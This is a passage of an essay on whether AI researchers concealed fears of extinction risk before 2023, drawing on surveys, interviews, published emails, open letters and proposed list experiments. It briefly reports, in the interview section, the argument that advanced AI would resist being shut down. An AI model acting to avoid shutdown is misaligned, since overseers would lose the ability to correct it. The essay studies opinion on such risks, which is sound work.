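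If researchers who thought a catastrophe plausible were twice as likely to respond as those who did not, the true share in the field would have been about 22 percent, and the average prediction would have been 15 points too high. If they were half as likely to respond, the true share would have been about 53 percent and the prediction 16 points too low. Only the second case would support Hendrycks. Worried researchers had no obvious reason to avoid a survey that covered many disputes in NLP, most of them unrelated to catastrophe. Michael and colleagues suspect that their own personal networks influenced who responded. One of the organizers, Samuel Bowman, had moved to Anthropic by the time the paper appeared, which may be a sign that those networks included more worried people than usual.

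### A weaker claim than extinction

The statement about catastrophe differs from the extinction statement because a disaster as bad as nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave billions alive. Respondents also imagined very different events. Some dismissed the idea because they thought nobody would give an AI system control of nuclear weapons, while others thought an error in a minor warning system could start a war during a crisis. Neither scenario requires machines more intelligent than people.

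"Plausible" is vaguer still. One reader of the forum post pointed out that one person might take it to mean a chance of at least 1 percent, and another only that they would accept it as the plot of a film. Many respondents who agreed can't have been very alarmed, since 23 percent of the whole sample thought both that such a catastrophe was plausible and that NLP research would have a good effect on the world. The question may also have missed some concerned people, because several respondents objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder version.

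The statement about AGI is an even poorer measure of fear, because someone excited by AGI's benefits could also agree that the field should give priority to understanding it.

Hendrycks was talking about "doomers", and many people who think a catastrophe is possible this century don't expect one. NLP researchers could have known that a third of their colleagues would call a catastrophe plausible and still have believed, rightly or wrongly, that only a handful were seriously afraid of extinction. The metasurvey is good evidence against the broader idea that researchers thought almost nobody around them took catastrophic risk from AI seriously, but it is only indirect evidence of what they thought their colleagues believed about extinction. It also covers only one subfield, and researchers in computer vision or robotics may have known less about their colleagues' views.

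Outsiders may have been more mistaken than researchers were. The reader who was most encouraged by the forum post had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or consider it potentially catastrophic. If that reaction was typical of people working on AI safety, some of them may have assumed that mainstream researchers had the same misconception about the field as they did.

Michael and colleagues think all the answers fall somewhere between sincere belief and signalling, since a person may agree with a statement to show which camp they belong to or to push back against what they see as the received wisdom. They argue that comparing the answers with the predictions is still meaningful because signalling affects both. But the comparison then shows how well researchers predicted what their colleagues would say in a survey. If many respondents had hidden their concern even there, and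 their colleagues had expected them to, the predicted and actual figures would have matched while private concern was higher than both.

### A view that was known but costly

Researchers can hide a concern even when everyone knows how common it is. In Kuran's model, whether a person speaks out depends on how many others do so publicly, not on how many privately agree. For example, some researchers might speak out only once 20 percent of their colleagues do. If they correctly believe that 36 percent think a catastrophe is plausible but hear only 2 percent say so, they will stay silent.

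The extinction statement could still have prompted her to speak by showing her that hundreds of others were willing to. This version of the concealment theory is consistent with the metasurvey, but it depends on there being penalties for speaking. Most of the evidence for those penalties, such as Krueger's account of mockery in Montreal, is from earlier years.

The accuracy of the predictions is a reason to doubt that the penalties were still severe in 2022. People learn what their colleagues think mainly by hearing them talk. If a strict taboo had kept nearly all worried researchers quiet, the others would have had little basis for estimating that more than a third of the field would call a catastrophe plausible. Three-quarters of the respondents followed or took part in discussions of NLP on Twitter, where that spring's impressive language models had revived arguments about AGI. Some may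 have inferred their colleagues' opinions from those arguments, or from their own uncertainty.

The results were public by August 2022, so NLP researchers could learn that the field was divided over AGI and that their colleagues knew it. Michael and colleagues hoped that publication would make this common knowledge. The main wave of public warnings did not come until the following spring. The delay proves little, because many researchers had probably never seen the survey, but it fits the idea that a list of respected names does more than an anonymous percentage to encourage people to speak openly.

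## What researchers said in interviews, letters and private correspondence

Interviews and letters from before 2023 show better than survey answers whether researchers already had a worry to hide. They show that some researchers worried openly and that many others hardly knew the arguments. They contain little sign that ordinary researchers had been secretly afraid for years.

### Vael Gates's interviews in 2022

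In February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field and the risks of advanced AI. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations.

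Gates (2022) left risks from advanced AI out of the invitation to avoid a sample of people who already cared about them. Few people replied, and Gates thought this had skewed the sample toward friendly people. More than a third of the interviewees were doctoral students, and the median age was about 30. Having a young sample helps here, because junior researchers had the most to lose by raising an unpopular worry in front of a supervisor.

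The video interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates paid the interviewees, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, and 83 of the 97 agreed to let Gates publish their transcripts without their names. They were not fully anonymous, because Gates knew who they were. But Gates was a stranger to most of them and had little influence over their careers, so they had less reason to be guarded than with a colleague.

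Gates began by asking about the benefits and risks of AI in general. The worries that came up included biased decisions, surveillance, military uses and another AI winter. Gates then asked when AI might be capable enough to run a company, and what the interviewee thought of two arguments for danger. The alignment argument is that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the shutdown argument is that they will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

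Three-quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. Very few knew the two arguments in any detail, and Gates said the ideas were "often quite new to them". Most had not thought about what the world might look like in 50 years.

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 said at some point that it was valid and 58 said at some point that it was not, so at least 18 said both. Some objected that researchers would solve the problem as a normal part of developing AI, or that companies would test systems before releasing them. The shutdown argument met more resistance. Many interviewees thought that designers would not build systems with an incentive to avoid being shut down, or that people would be watching closely enough to intervene.

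By these figures, roughly 25 interviewees, about a quarter of the sample, could have been hiding a fear of misaligned AI. Of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment, which leaves 25 who knew of the field and accepted its central argument. The true number could be higher, because a person can worry about a problem without knowing its name. But it is probably much lower, because accepting that AI could be dangerous is a far weaker view than fearing extinction. Seventeen interviewees said they were more concerned about people misusing AI, and 11 thought advanced AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

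Gates contacted the interviewees again five or six months later. About half (51 percent) said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. An hour's conversation would probably have had less effect on people who had already been worrying for years. The result also suggests that the arguments could influence researchers who had not yet seen ChatGPT, although Field found no clear effect from short written passages. Gates, however, had debated with the interviewees and answered their objections.

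That debating is also a weakness, because some interviewees may have agreed out of politeness or changed their minds during the call. Gates did not ask every interviewee every question, and an assistant sorted most of the answers into categories without a systematic check. Russia invaded Ukraine partway through the interviews, which may have made catastrophes of all kinds seem more likely.

Gates did not ask whether people had been keeping fears to themselves. One person had tried research on long-term safety and found it depressing because nobody nearby was working on it, which is close to the loneliness Hendrycks had in mind. More often, people saw the problem as someone else's to work on. Gates asked 55 people whether they might work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Others said they had different priorities or skills, or wanted to see examples of the danger in existing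 systems first. Researchers who feel this way can accept an argument and never mention it again without hiding what they believe.

### Answers given for publication

A decade earlier, Alexander Kruel had emailed similar questions to AI researchers. Between 2011 and 2013 he posted their replies under the name XiXiDu on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. His standard email, reproduced in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, asked for permission to publish the answers. The replies are therefore evidence of what researchers were willing to say publicly, and anyone who wanted to hide their views could have ignored him.

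Those who did answer disagreed widely. In one set of replies published by XiXiDu, Peter Bentley of University College London wrote that a pot plant was more likely to take over the world than a self-aware AI. Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, said the probability of extinction from AI was low compared with other causes.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of the field, put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 0.01 percent. But he also gave a 90 percent chance that machines would do about 80 percent of human jobs as well as people by 2100, and a 90 percent chance that such a machine would make itself vastly superhuman within five years. Together, these imply a chance of about 81 percent that superhuman AI arrives around the end of the century, and that it would kill everyone in only about one case in 8,000. He called his answers "maybe hasty", but they show that a researcher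 could expect superhuman AI and sincerely see almost no danger of extinction.

David Plaisted, of the University of North Carolina, had been surprised "that people are not more concerned about such things". He added that he wasn't worried himself, because the problems of building AI still seemed so difficult. Bengio later said the same thought had reassured him. If Plaisted meant what he wrote, he was not hiding any concern, though faster progress could have made him worried.

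Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, was far more worried. He told Kruel in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Asked about the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI, he said it might be 5 percent or 50 percent, and that nobody had a good estimate. He also predicted that the study of such risks would stay on the fringe until people took seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive within their lifetimes. His prediction, made 11 years before ChatGPT, is close to the explanation that new systems changed researchers' minds.

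The social pressure on LessWrong was the opposite of what Krueger felt in Montreal. LessWrong readers criticized sceptical answers so freely that one interviewee wrote to Kruel, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." Another said the comments might put them off having their answers posted. As Kuran's theory would suggest, people were penalized for different opinions depending on the audience.

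Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was talking privately to AI developers in the same period. In a May 2011 phone call, he said that developers "aren't necessarily aware of these issues", according to a paraphrased transcript he edited with Karnofsky (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn was himself concerned about AI, so a worried developer had little reason to hide that worry from him. Two years later, Krueger had a similar impression that most researchers had not really thought about extinction.

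### Public letters and earlier warnings

Stuart Russell began speaking publicly about the danger of AI in 2013. The following year he, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists wrote in a British newspaper that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. When he signed the extinction statement in 2023, he was repeating a concern he had already made public.

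In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter mentioned only "potential pitfalls", so a researcher could sign it without thinking about extinction. The 2017 Asilomar principles were more explicit. One called for efforts to reduce the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact, so someone who expected no impact could still agree with it. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, those who endorsed the principles included LeCun, who is sceptical of existential risk.

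These letters are therefore poor evidence of how many researchers feared extinction, but they show that a cautious researcher could respectably express some concern years before 2023. Krueger's colleagues could have signed alongside well-known scientists if they had wanted to say only that AI safety deserved attention.

Several prominent signatories of the extinction statement had spoken much more plainly before. Besides Russell, they include Legg, Krueger, Hinton, in his 2015 remarks to The New Yorker, and Sam Altman, who wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It is unclear how many of the other signatories had signed or said something similar. Each one who had reduces the number who could have been hiding their concern. But earlier statements are easiest to find for famous people,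 so we can infer little about the rest of the list from these few names.

### The emails of OpenAI's founders

Private letters and emails from the time would be the best evidence of concealment. The largest published collection comes from OpenAI's founders, whose emails became public through a lawsuit that one of them, Elon Musk, brought against the company.

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote in an email to Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that someone other than Google should therefore build it first. By November he was proposing bylaws requiring the new organization to get its board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. These emails show concern, but he had expressed stronger concern on his public blog three months before the first email.

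In a June 2015 email to Musk, Altman suggested waiting to release an open letter on regulating AI, which the two had been discussing, until their laboratory was under way. He offered to leave Musk's name off and suspected that "after it's out more people will be willing to get behind it". Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman evidently believed that some people would support the letter only once others had gone first, as Kuran's thresholds describe. But the letter was about regulation, and he didn't say whether these people were hiding a fear of AI or were merely cautious about signing things.

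Ilya Sutskever's emails appear to show a gap between private and public belief. In January 2016, when OpenAI's founders were praising openness in interviews, a correspondent warned them that publishing everything could be dangerous. Sutskever told his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, though he thought sharing everything was still right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

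But the founders did not keep this reservation entirely private. In March 2016 another founder, Greg Brockman, drafted answers for a fact-checker at *Wired*, including the point that it "might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". His wording for the press was milder than Sutskever's private wording, but he did not pretend to hold the opposite view.

Much of the fear in these emails concerned who would control powerful AI, a fear someone could have without expecting extinction. In 2017, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also wrote that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AI dictatorship.

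The parties to a lawsuit choose documents that help their case, so the published emails may leave out conversations about extinction that had no legal use. The emails are also a poor guide to what ordinary researchers thought, because the founders considered human-level AI worth building a laboratory for when many academics found the idea faintly embarrassing. Even if every founder had been hiding a fear of extinction, that would not show that doctoral students in computer vision were hiding one too.

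### Speaking inside the AI companies after 2023

If Kuran's model is right, the extinction statement should have brought public and private beliefs closer together. By then the old stigma had clearly weakened for academics, but employees of AI companies faced another obstacle.

In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. According to The Hill, they wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns" and asked companies to stop forbidding criticism related to risk. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous.

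A confidentiality agreement, unlike mockery, stays in force no matter how many people come to agree with the person who signed it. If such agreements sustained a gap between what people said privately and publicly, that would not contradict Kuran's theory, because speaking openly would still be risky for those people. It would also not be evidence that academics had been hiding anything before 2023, since most of them had signed no such agreement.

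By July 2026, employees could at least speak as part of a large group. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They warned of "a real risk" that AI's abilities would grow faster than people could understand or control, but did not mention extinction.

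Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed by name, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list made on the day of release, in which 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. The share was larger in 2024, but that letter criticized the signatories' employers. It is more surprising that so many people withheld their names from a statement that their employers supported and their own chief executive or chief scientist had signed. Some anonymous signatories may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

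The signatories were a small minority of staff at their companies, making up 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind, according to a count quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and include people who do no research, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher.

The statement also shows how a group can sound calmer than its members. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that it was "softpedaling" a danger that experts put at anywhere from 2 percent to more than 90 percent. The blogger thezvi agreed that parts of it were deliberately ambiguous, but thought this was the right choice because it brought in more signatures. Some signatories were much blunter in their own comments. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without knowing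 how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, signed the same short text but worried that slowing AI down carelessly could do more harm than good.

Two signatories wrote about the problem that Hendrycks had raised in 2023, and both still saw a need, three years after the extinction statement, to show insiders what other insiders thought. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need a way to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at every lab, in China as well as the United States, saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

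### Jacob Coxon's claim

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement under his own name, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a widely read post, he said the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

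Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic replied within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science research, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Axios reported.

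Both men confirmed the fear, but their replies are not good evidence that people conceal it. If anything, the replies are evidence against strong concealment at Anthropic, since two team leaders felt able to state the fear under their own names while still employed there. However, Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity, so Marks may have been free to say things that the company would not say officially.

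If Marks is right about seniority, one possible reason is that senior employees know more about unreleased systems. Another is that they may have joined early, when Anthropic was small and attracted people who were already worried about AI. In that case their concern would reflect who chose to work there, and would not be evidence of what senior researchers elsewhere thought.

Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race. So even by his account, not everyone at the leading labs was privately terrified.

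The gap he described is also narrower than the one Hendrycks described in 2023. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all signed the extinction statement, so they had publicly acknowledged that AI might kill everyone. They could still hide how likely they thought it was, how soon it might happen and how frightened they were. Someone who tells an interviewer that the risks are "serious" and tells friends that their children may not grow up is publicly understating a fear without denying it.

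### Money and the limits of one report

By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan reported that Anthropic might seek a valuation close to $2 trillion and OpenAI more than $1 trillion. An employee whose savings depend on the share price has a reason not to frighten investors or regulators.

Sceptics suspect the opposite incentive, as Chollet did in 2023. According to Fortune (2026), they see the warnings as a way to make the companies' products seem all-powerful. Both effects are plausible, and they may differ between audiences, since a warning that impresses an investor could alarm a regulator. It's impossible to tell whether people with shares publicly understate or overstate what they believe without knowing which effect is stronger.

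Coxon's finances make him a more credible source than most. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by raising the company's valuation. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he had publicly accused it of acting irresponsibly. His admission that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety also makes him more credible, because it weakened his case.

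He had been at Anthropic for only four months, however, and his post did not identify the people who had confided in him. Like Hendrycks, he may have heard mostly from worried colleagues. Reporters at Axios offered some independent support, writing that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded "increasingly spooked" over months of conversations. But the reporters did not name these people either, or compare their private statements with their public ones.

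Even a well-documented gap in 2026 would be weak evidence about 2022, because the fear could have arisen in between.

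## Tests that could tell the explanations apart

The surveys, interviews and letters from before 2023 were not designed to test whether AI researchers were hiding concern about extinction. Political scientists and economists have methods for detecting hidden views, but no published study appears to have applied them to this question. A study done now would show what researchers conceal today, so finding out what they concealed in 2022 would require records from that time.

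### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people report a view without revealing that they personally hold it. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) used the method to test whether Russians were honest when they told pollsters they supported Vladimir Putin.

In January 2015, researchers randomly divided about 1,600 Russians into two groups. One group saw the names of three politicians and said how many of them they supported, but not which ones. The other group did the same with a list that also included Putin. The average answers were 1.11 and 1.92. Because the groups were assigned at random, the difference of 0.81 implies that about 81 percent supported Putin. When asked directly, 86 percent said they did, and the five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

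In 2020 and 2021 the gap was much larger, between 9 and 23 points. This could mean that many people had become afraid to admit their opposition, but the experiment also found large gaps for political figures whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie about. In March 2021, 56 percent said directly that they supported Fidel Castro, whereas the list experiment implied 34 percent. The gap for the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was just as wide.

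Frye and colleagues concluded that people tend to undercount when a list gets longer, a flaw called *artificial deflation*. On balance, they thought Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested. Without the tests on Castro and Brezhnev, they might have reported that a fifth of Russians were hiding their opposition.

### A list experiment for AI researchers

To apply this method to AI, a survey team could show half of a sample of researchers three ordinary statements, such as "I reviewed papers for a conference this year". The other half would see the same three and a fourth: "There is at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction." Everyone would say how many statements they agreed with. If the averages were 1.40 and 1.75, about 35 percent of researchers would hold the view in the fourth statement.

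The difficulty is getting enough people. The *standard error* is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate. If *N* people are split evenly between the two lists, and their counts have a standard deviation of *s*, it is:

√(*s*² / (*N*/2) + *s*² / (*N*/2)) = 2*s* / √*N*

With a standard deviation of 1 and the NLP survey's 327 participants, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. An estimate of 35 percent would then be compatible with anything from 13 to 57 percent. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would require 1,600 participants.

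| People taking part | Standard error | Gap the experiment would probably find |
|---|---|---|
| 327 | 11.1 points | 31 points |
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 18 points |
| 1,600 | 5.0 points | 14 points |
| 2,778 | 3.8 points | 11 points |

The last column shows the size of real gap that a conventional test would detect four times out of five, which is 2.8 times the standard error. This calculation leaves out the smaller error in the direct question, so the gaps needed are slightly larger than shown.

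A sample of 1,600 is realistic, because Grace and colleagues received 2,778 responses in 2023. But the gap may well be smaller than 14 points. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared three decades of list experiments with answers to direct questions. In the 196 cases where people were expected to hide something, the list experiments gave estimates that were only 4 points higher on average. Detecting a gap that small would take a sample of about 19,600 AI researchers.

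A *double list experiment* has about the same effect as doubling the number of people in a sample. Everyone answers two lists, one of which, chosen at random, includes the sensitive statement. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used this design to ask online survey workers whether they had ever completed a study with help from AI. They gave the double list to 1,996 people and asked another 504 directly. With 2,778 AI researchers, a double list could probably detect a gap of 7 or 8 points.

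### What the lists could miss

In Russia, people were suspected of exaggerating their support for Putin, so undercounting looked like dishonesty. But AI researchers are suspected of understating their concern, and undercounting could cancel out the evidence that they did. A careful team would therefore include a harmless statement to check for undercounting, as Frye and colleagues did with Castro.

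Careless answers, by contrast, inflate the estimate when a view is rare. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four, so half of them will appear to hold the view. If the true share is 10 percent and a tenth of the sample answers at random, the estimate rises to 14 percent, and a survey team could mistake the extra four points for hidden concern.

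List experiments, like ordinary anonymous surveys, can't detect concern in people who avoid thinking about a danger, as Bengio did. They also give results only for whole groups, as *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) points out, so they can't show whether the people hiding their concern were the ones who later signed the extinction statement.

More fundamentally, a list experiment compares two kinds of private answer. According to Blair and colleagues, people misreport their views in a survey only if they have someone in mind who could learn their answer, would prefer a different one and could punish them for it. A researcher filling in an anonymous form at home may have no such person in mind. If so, the experiment would find no gap between the two kinds of answer. That would mean anonymous surveys can be trusted, but the same researcher might still hide worries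 about extinction from colleagues every day.

A simpler experiment would test for that directly. A team could ask 1,600 researchers the same question and tell a randomly chosen half that it would publish their answers with their names. If about 35 percent expressed concern, the standard error of the difference between the halves would be only 2.4 points. Some people in the named group would refuse to answer, and leaving them out could hide the effect, so the team should compare the share of everyone invited in each half who expressed concern.

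The closest published work is on other subjects. *Hidden Topics* (2026) describes list experiments on AI models, which can answer the same question thousands of times, so sample size is hardly a problem.

### Comparing answers when the risk of speaking changes

Sometimes an event changes the risk of speaking while a survey is under way. In September 2006 China's leaders abruptly dismissed Chen Liangyu, the popular Communist Party chief of Shanghai, and accused him of corruption. Jiang and Yang (2013), in *Lying or Believing?*, used a national survey that was in progress at the time. Interviewers had spoken to 119 people in Shanghai before the announcement and spoke to 281 afterwards. Jiang and Yang used changes in other provinces to estimate what would have happened in Shanghai without the purge.

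After the purge, people in Shanghai agreed more with openly political statements such as "Following the government can never be wrong", but their answers to less sensitive questions became more negative. Reported happiness fell by about half a standard deviation, and people were less likely to say that courts were independent of the government. Jiang and Yang concluded that many people were professing loyalty they did not feel.

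Happiness is a loose measure of political support, and Shanghai residents could have been sad to lose Chen while sincerely respecting a government strong enough to remove him. Jiang and Yang reasoned that people with this respect should also have wanted the state to run more industries, but they did not. If the loyalty was sincere, it is also hard to explain why respondents expressed more support to older interviewers, whom they could more easily have mistaken for officials.

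AI researchers probably risked less by expressing concern in 2023 than they had before. If they had been hiding their concern, they should have become more willing to make openly alarmed statements, while their answers to indirect questions, such as whether they would advise a talented student to work on AI safety, stayed about the same. If both became more alarmed, researchers had probably changed their minds, although this comparison could not show whether they did so because of new systems or because of their colleagues.

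ChatGPT, GPT-4 and both open letters all came between the two main surveys, so neither was running at the time. A regular survey could track opinion through the next such event. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts. If a famous sceptic changed sides, the organizers could compare answers from the months before and after.

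The panel survey also covers second-order beliefs. In one question, quoted in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), experts predicted on average that 23 percent of the panel would say AI progress by 2030 had been rapid. The organizers at first reported this figure as the probability of rapid progress and changed the wording after readers objected. Anyone using such data to look for pluralistic ignorance would have to distinguish predictions of the panel's answers from the probability of rapid progress.

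Jiang and Yang's results also suggest which AI researchers to study. The gap between what people said and what they seemed to feel was widest among wealthy people, graduates, frequent internet users and public employees. These groups had access to information that contradicted the official story, and they had a lot to lose. By this logic, the AI researchers most likely to have hidden their concern would be those who had read the arguments for extinction risk and depended on a supervisor who mocked those arguments. Researchers who had never read the arguments had less to conceal, whatever their supervisor thought.

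### Telling people what their colleagues think

If people keep quiet because they wrongly think they are alone, correcting the mistake should change what they do. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually have the final word on whether their wives work. They recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh in groups of 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their group agreed.

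The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing up his wife for a job-matching service. The service was chosen by 32 percent of the men who had heard the figure and 23 percent of those who had not. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the wives of men who had heard the figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives.

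Bursztyn and colleagues also ran a list experiment, in a separate national sample, to check whether men were exaggerating their support to please the researchers. Support was 80 percent in the list experiment and 82 percent in direct answers. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that people underestimate this support, but found markedly different patterns in questions about how mothers' work affects their families. People who misjudge opinion on one question may therefore not misjudge it on related ones. The NLP survey asked about catastrophe, so its results may not apply to extinction.

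The researchers in the Saudi experiment didn't ask the men for their own opinions again after telling them what others thought, so we don't know whether any of them changed their minds. Most had supported women's work from the start, so the information probably freed them to act on their views, but it could also have persuaded some of the others. Sign-ups rose by about 11 points among the 65 men who had been opposed, but that group was too small to rule out chance.

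An experiment could close this gap by asking AI researchers for their private views before and after half of them learn what share of their colleagues expressed concern in an anonymous survey. The team would then invite everyone to sign a public statement and measure the information's effect as the difference in signatures between the halves. If the additional signers were already concerned before the experiment, that would point to preference falsification, whereas if they became concerned only after learning their colleagues' views, that would point to a change in private belief.

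| Private view before | Private view after | Likely reason for signing |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Concerned | Had been holding back |
| Not concerned | Concerned | Social proof |
| Not concerned | Not concerned | Pressure to conform |

If researchers form their views mainly by using AI systems, the information should make little difference to what they believe or sign. People may also stay silent merely because nobody has asked them to speak, but both halves would get the same invitation, so having an occasion to sign could not explain a difference between them.

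The team would need a way to connect each person's answers without learning who gave them. Bursztyn and colleagues later matched most of their participants by the last three digits of their phone numbers. A public signature makes this harder, because researchers may not answer honestly if they know that someone could later connect their answers to their name.

Such an experiment would need more AI researchers than some earlier ones have had. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) showed each version of a hypothetical scenario to between 168 and 179 AI researchers. With groups of that size, the standard error would be nearly 5 points, and the experiment could easily miss an effect as large as the one in Riyadh. With 500 researchers in each group, the standard error would fall below 3 points.

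The extinction statement has also been public since 2023. If telling researchers what their colleagues think no longer affects them, they may have already learned it from the statement. The experiment could show that this kind of influence exists among AI researchers, but not how much of it occurred in 2023.

### Linking one person's answers over time

For 2023 itself, the most useful test would compare the same people's answers before and after, because averages can hide changes in opposite directions. The share of AI Impacts respondents with high estimates fell by ten points between 2022 and 2023. In a group of 100 people, that could mean that ten became less worried and nobody else changed. It could also mean that 30 became less worried and 20 became more worried, and those 20 might be the kind of people who signed.

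AI researchers have taken part in a linked survey before. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes the first such study of AI forecasts the team knew of. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The date by which the group gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change could have been due to chance.

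If signatories had already reported high estimates in summer 2022, that would support the view that concern existed before the warnings, though not that anyone had been hiding it. If their estimates were low in 2022 and high in 2023, that would mean they had changed their minds. Signatories with low estimates in both years would resemble Schneier. Separating social proof from the effect of new systems would also require comparing researchers whose close colleagues had signed with similar researchers whose colleagues had not.

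Very few signatories could be matched to their 2022 survey answers. Only about one in twelve eligible authors took part, so if 150 of the first signatories had been eligible, about 13 would have answered. Matching them would require their consent, and the organizers would need to have kept a way to link answers to names. Thirteen people are too few to settle the question, but their answers from before ChatGPT would be better evidence than their memories of what they thought then.

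Linked answers also don't show what caused a change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports anonymous estimates from 89 people before and after an event at Harvard University. The average rose from about 51 to 57 percent. The audience may have responded to the speakers' arguments, the speakers' standing or the mood in the room, and there was no comparison group of people who didn't attend.

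### The order of signatures

The Center for AI Safety probably has a record of when each person agreed to sign. That record and public information about who worked with whom could show whether signatures clustered among co-authors and labmates, as they should if researchers influenced one another.

Such a cluster could still be misleading, because co-authors tend to have similar opinions and the organizers may have written to a whole laboratory on the same day. Another test could look at people who had been invited but had not signed by 30 May, when the names became public. A jump in their signatures over the next few days would suggest that seeing the names influenced them. However, the news coverage that day also reminded people of the unanswered invitation, which could explain a jump too.

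It is even harder to tell whether the earlier names persuaded later signers or made them feel safe to sign. Someone who fears a penalty is likely to wait for the people who could impose it, such as a supervisor or department head, whereas someone looking for guidance is likely to wait for the experts they trust most, wherever those experts work. If a student ignored Hinton's warnings for weeks and then signed the day after a sceptical supervisor did, the student was probably afraid of the supervisor. But students often trust their supervisors' judgement too, so many cases would be ambiguous.

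### Invitations and refusals

If some invitation emails mentioned that Hinton had signed and others did not, comparing the share of recipients in each group who signed could come close to an experiment. But recruiters may have mentioned him mainly to people they expected to be hesitant, or mainly to people who admired him, and either would distort the comparison.

Chance differences in timing would be more informative. Suppose the organizers wrote to 200 researchers the day before Hinton signed and to 200 similar researchers the day after, mentioning his name only to the second group. If 20 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second signed, the difference would be more than twice its standard error of 4.3 points. That would show that his name had an effect, which would be hard to explain if everyone had made up their mind after using GPT-4. A difference near zero would count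 against both kinds of cascade, but less strongly if most recipients already knew Hinton's views from the newspapers.

The replies of people who refused may be even more valuable. Someone who wrote, "I agree, but my department would never forgive me", was hiding a concern and explained why, before anyone knew how the statement would be received. A reply of "I don't believe this" would be evidence against preference falsification. Some replies that blamed colleagues would be polite excuses, since it is easier to blame a department than to tell a persistent colleague that the worry is silly. But if the files contained hardly any replies that blamed colleagues, it would be hard to argue that fear of them had silenced many of the people invited.

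### Private messages

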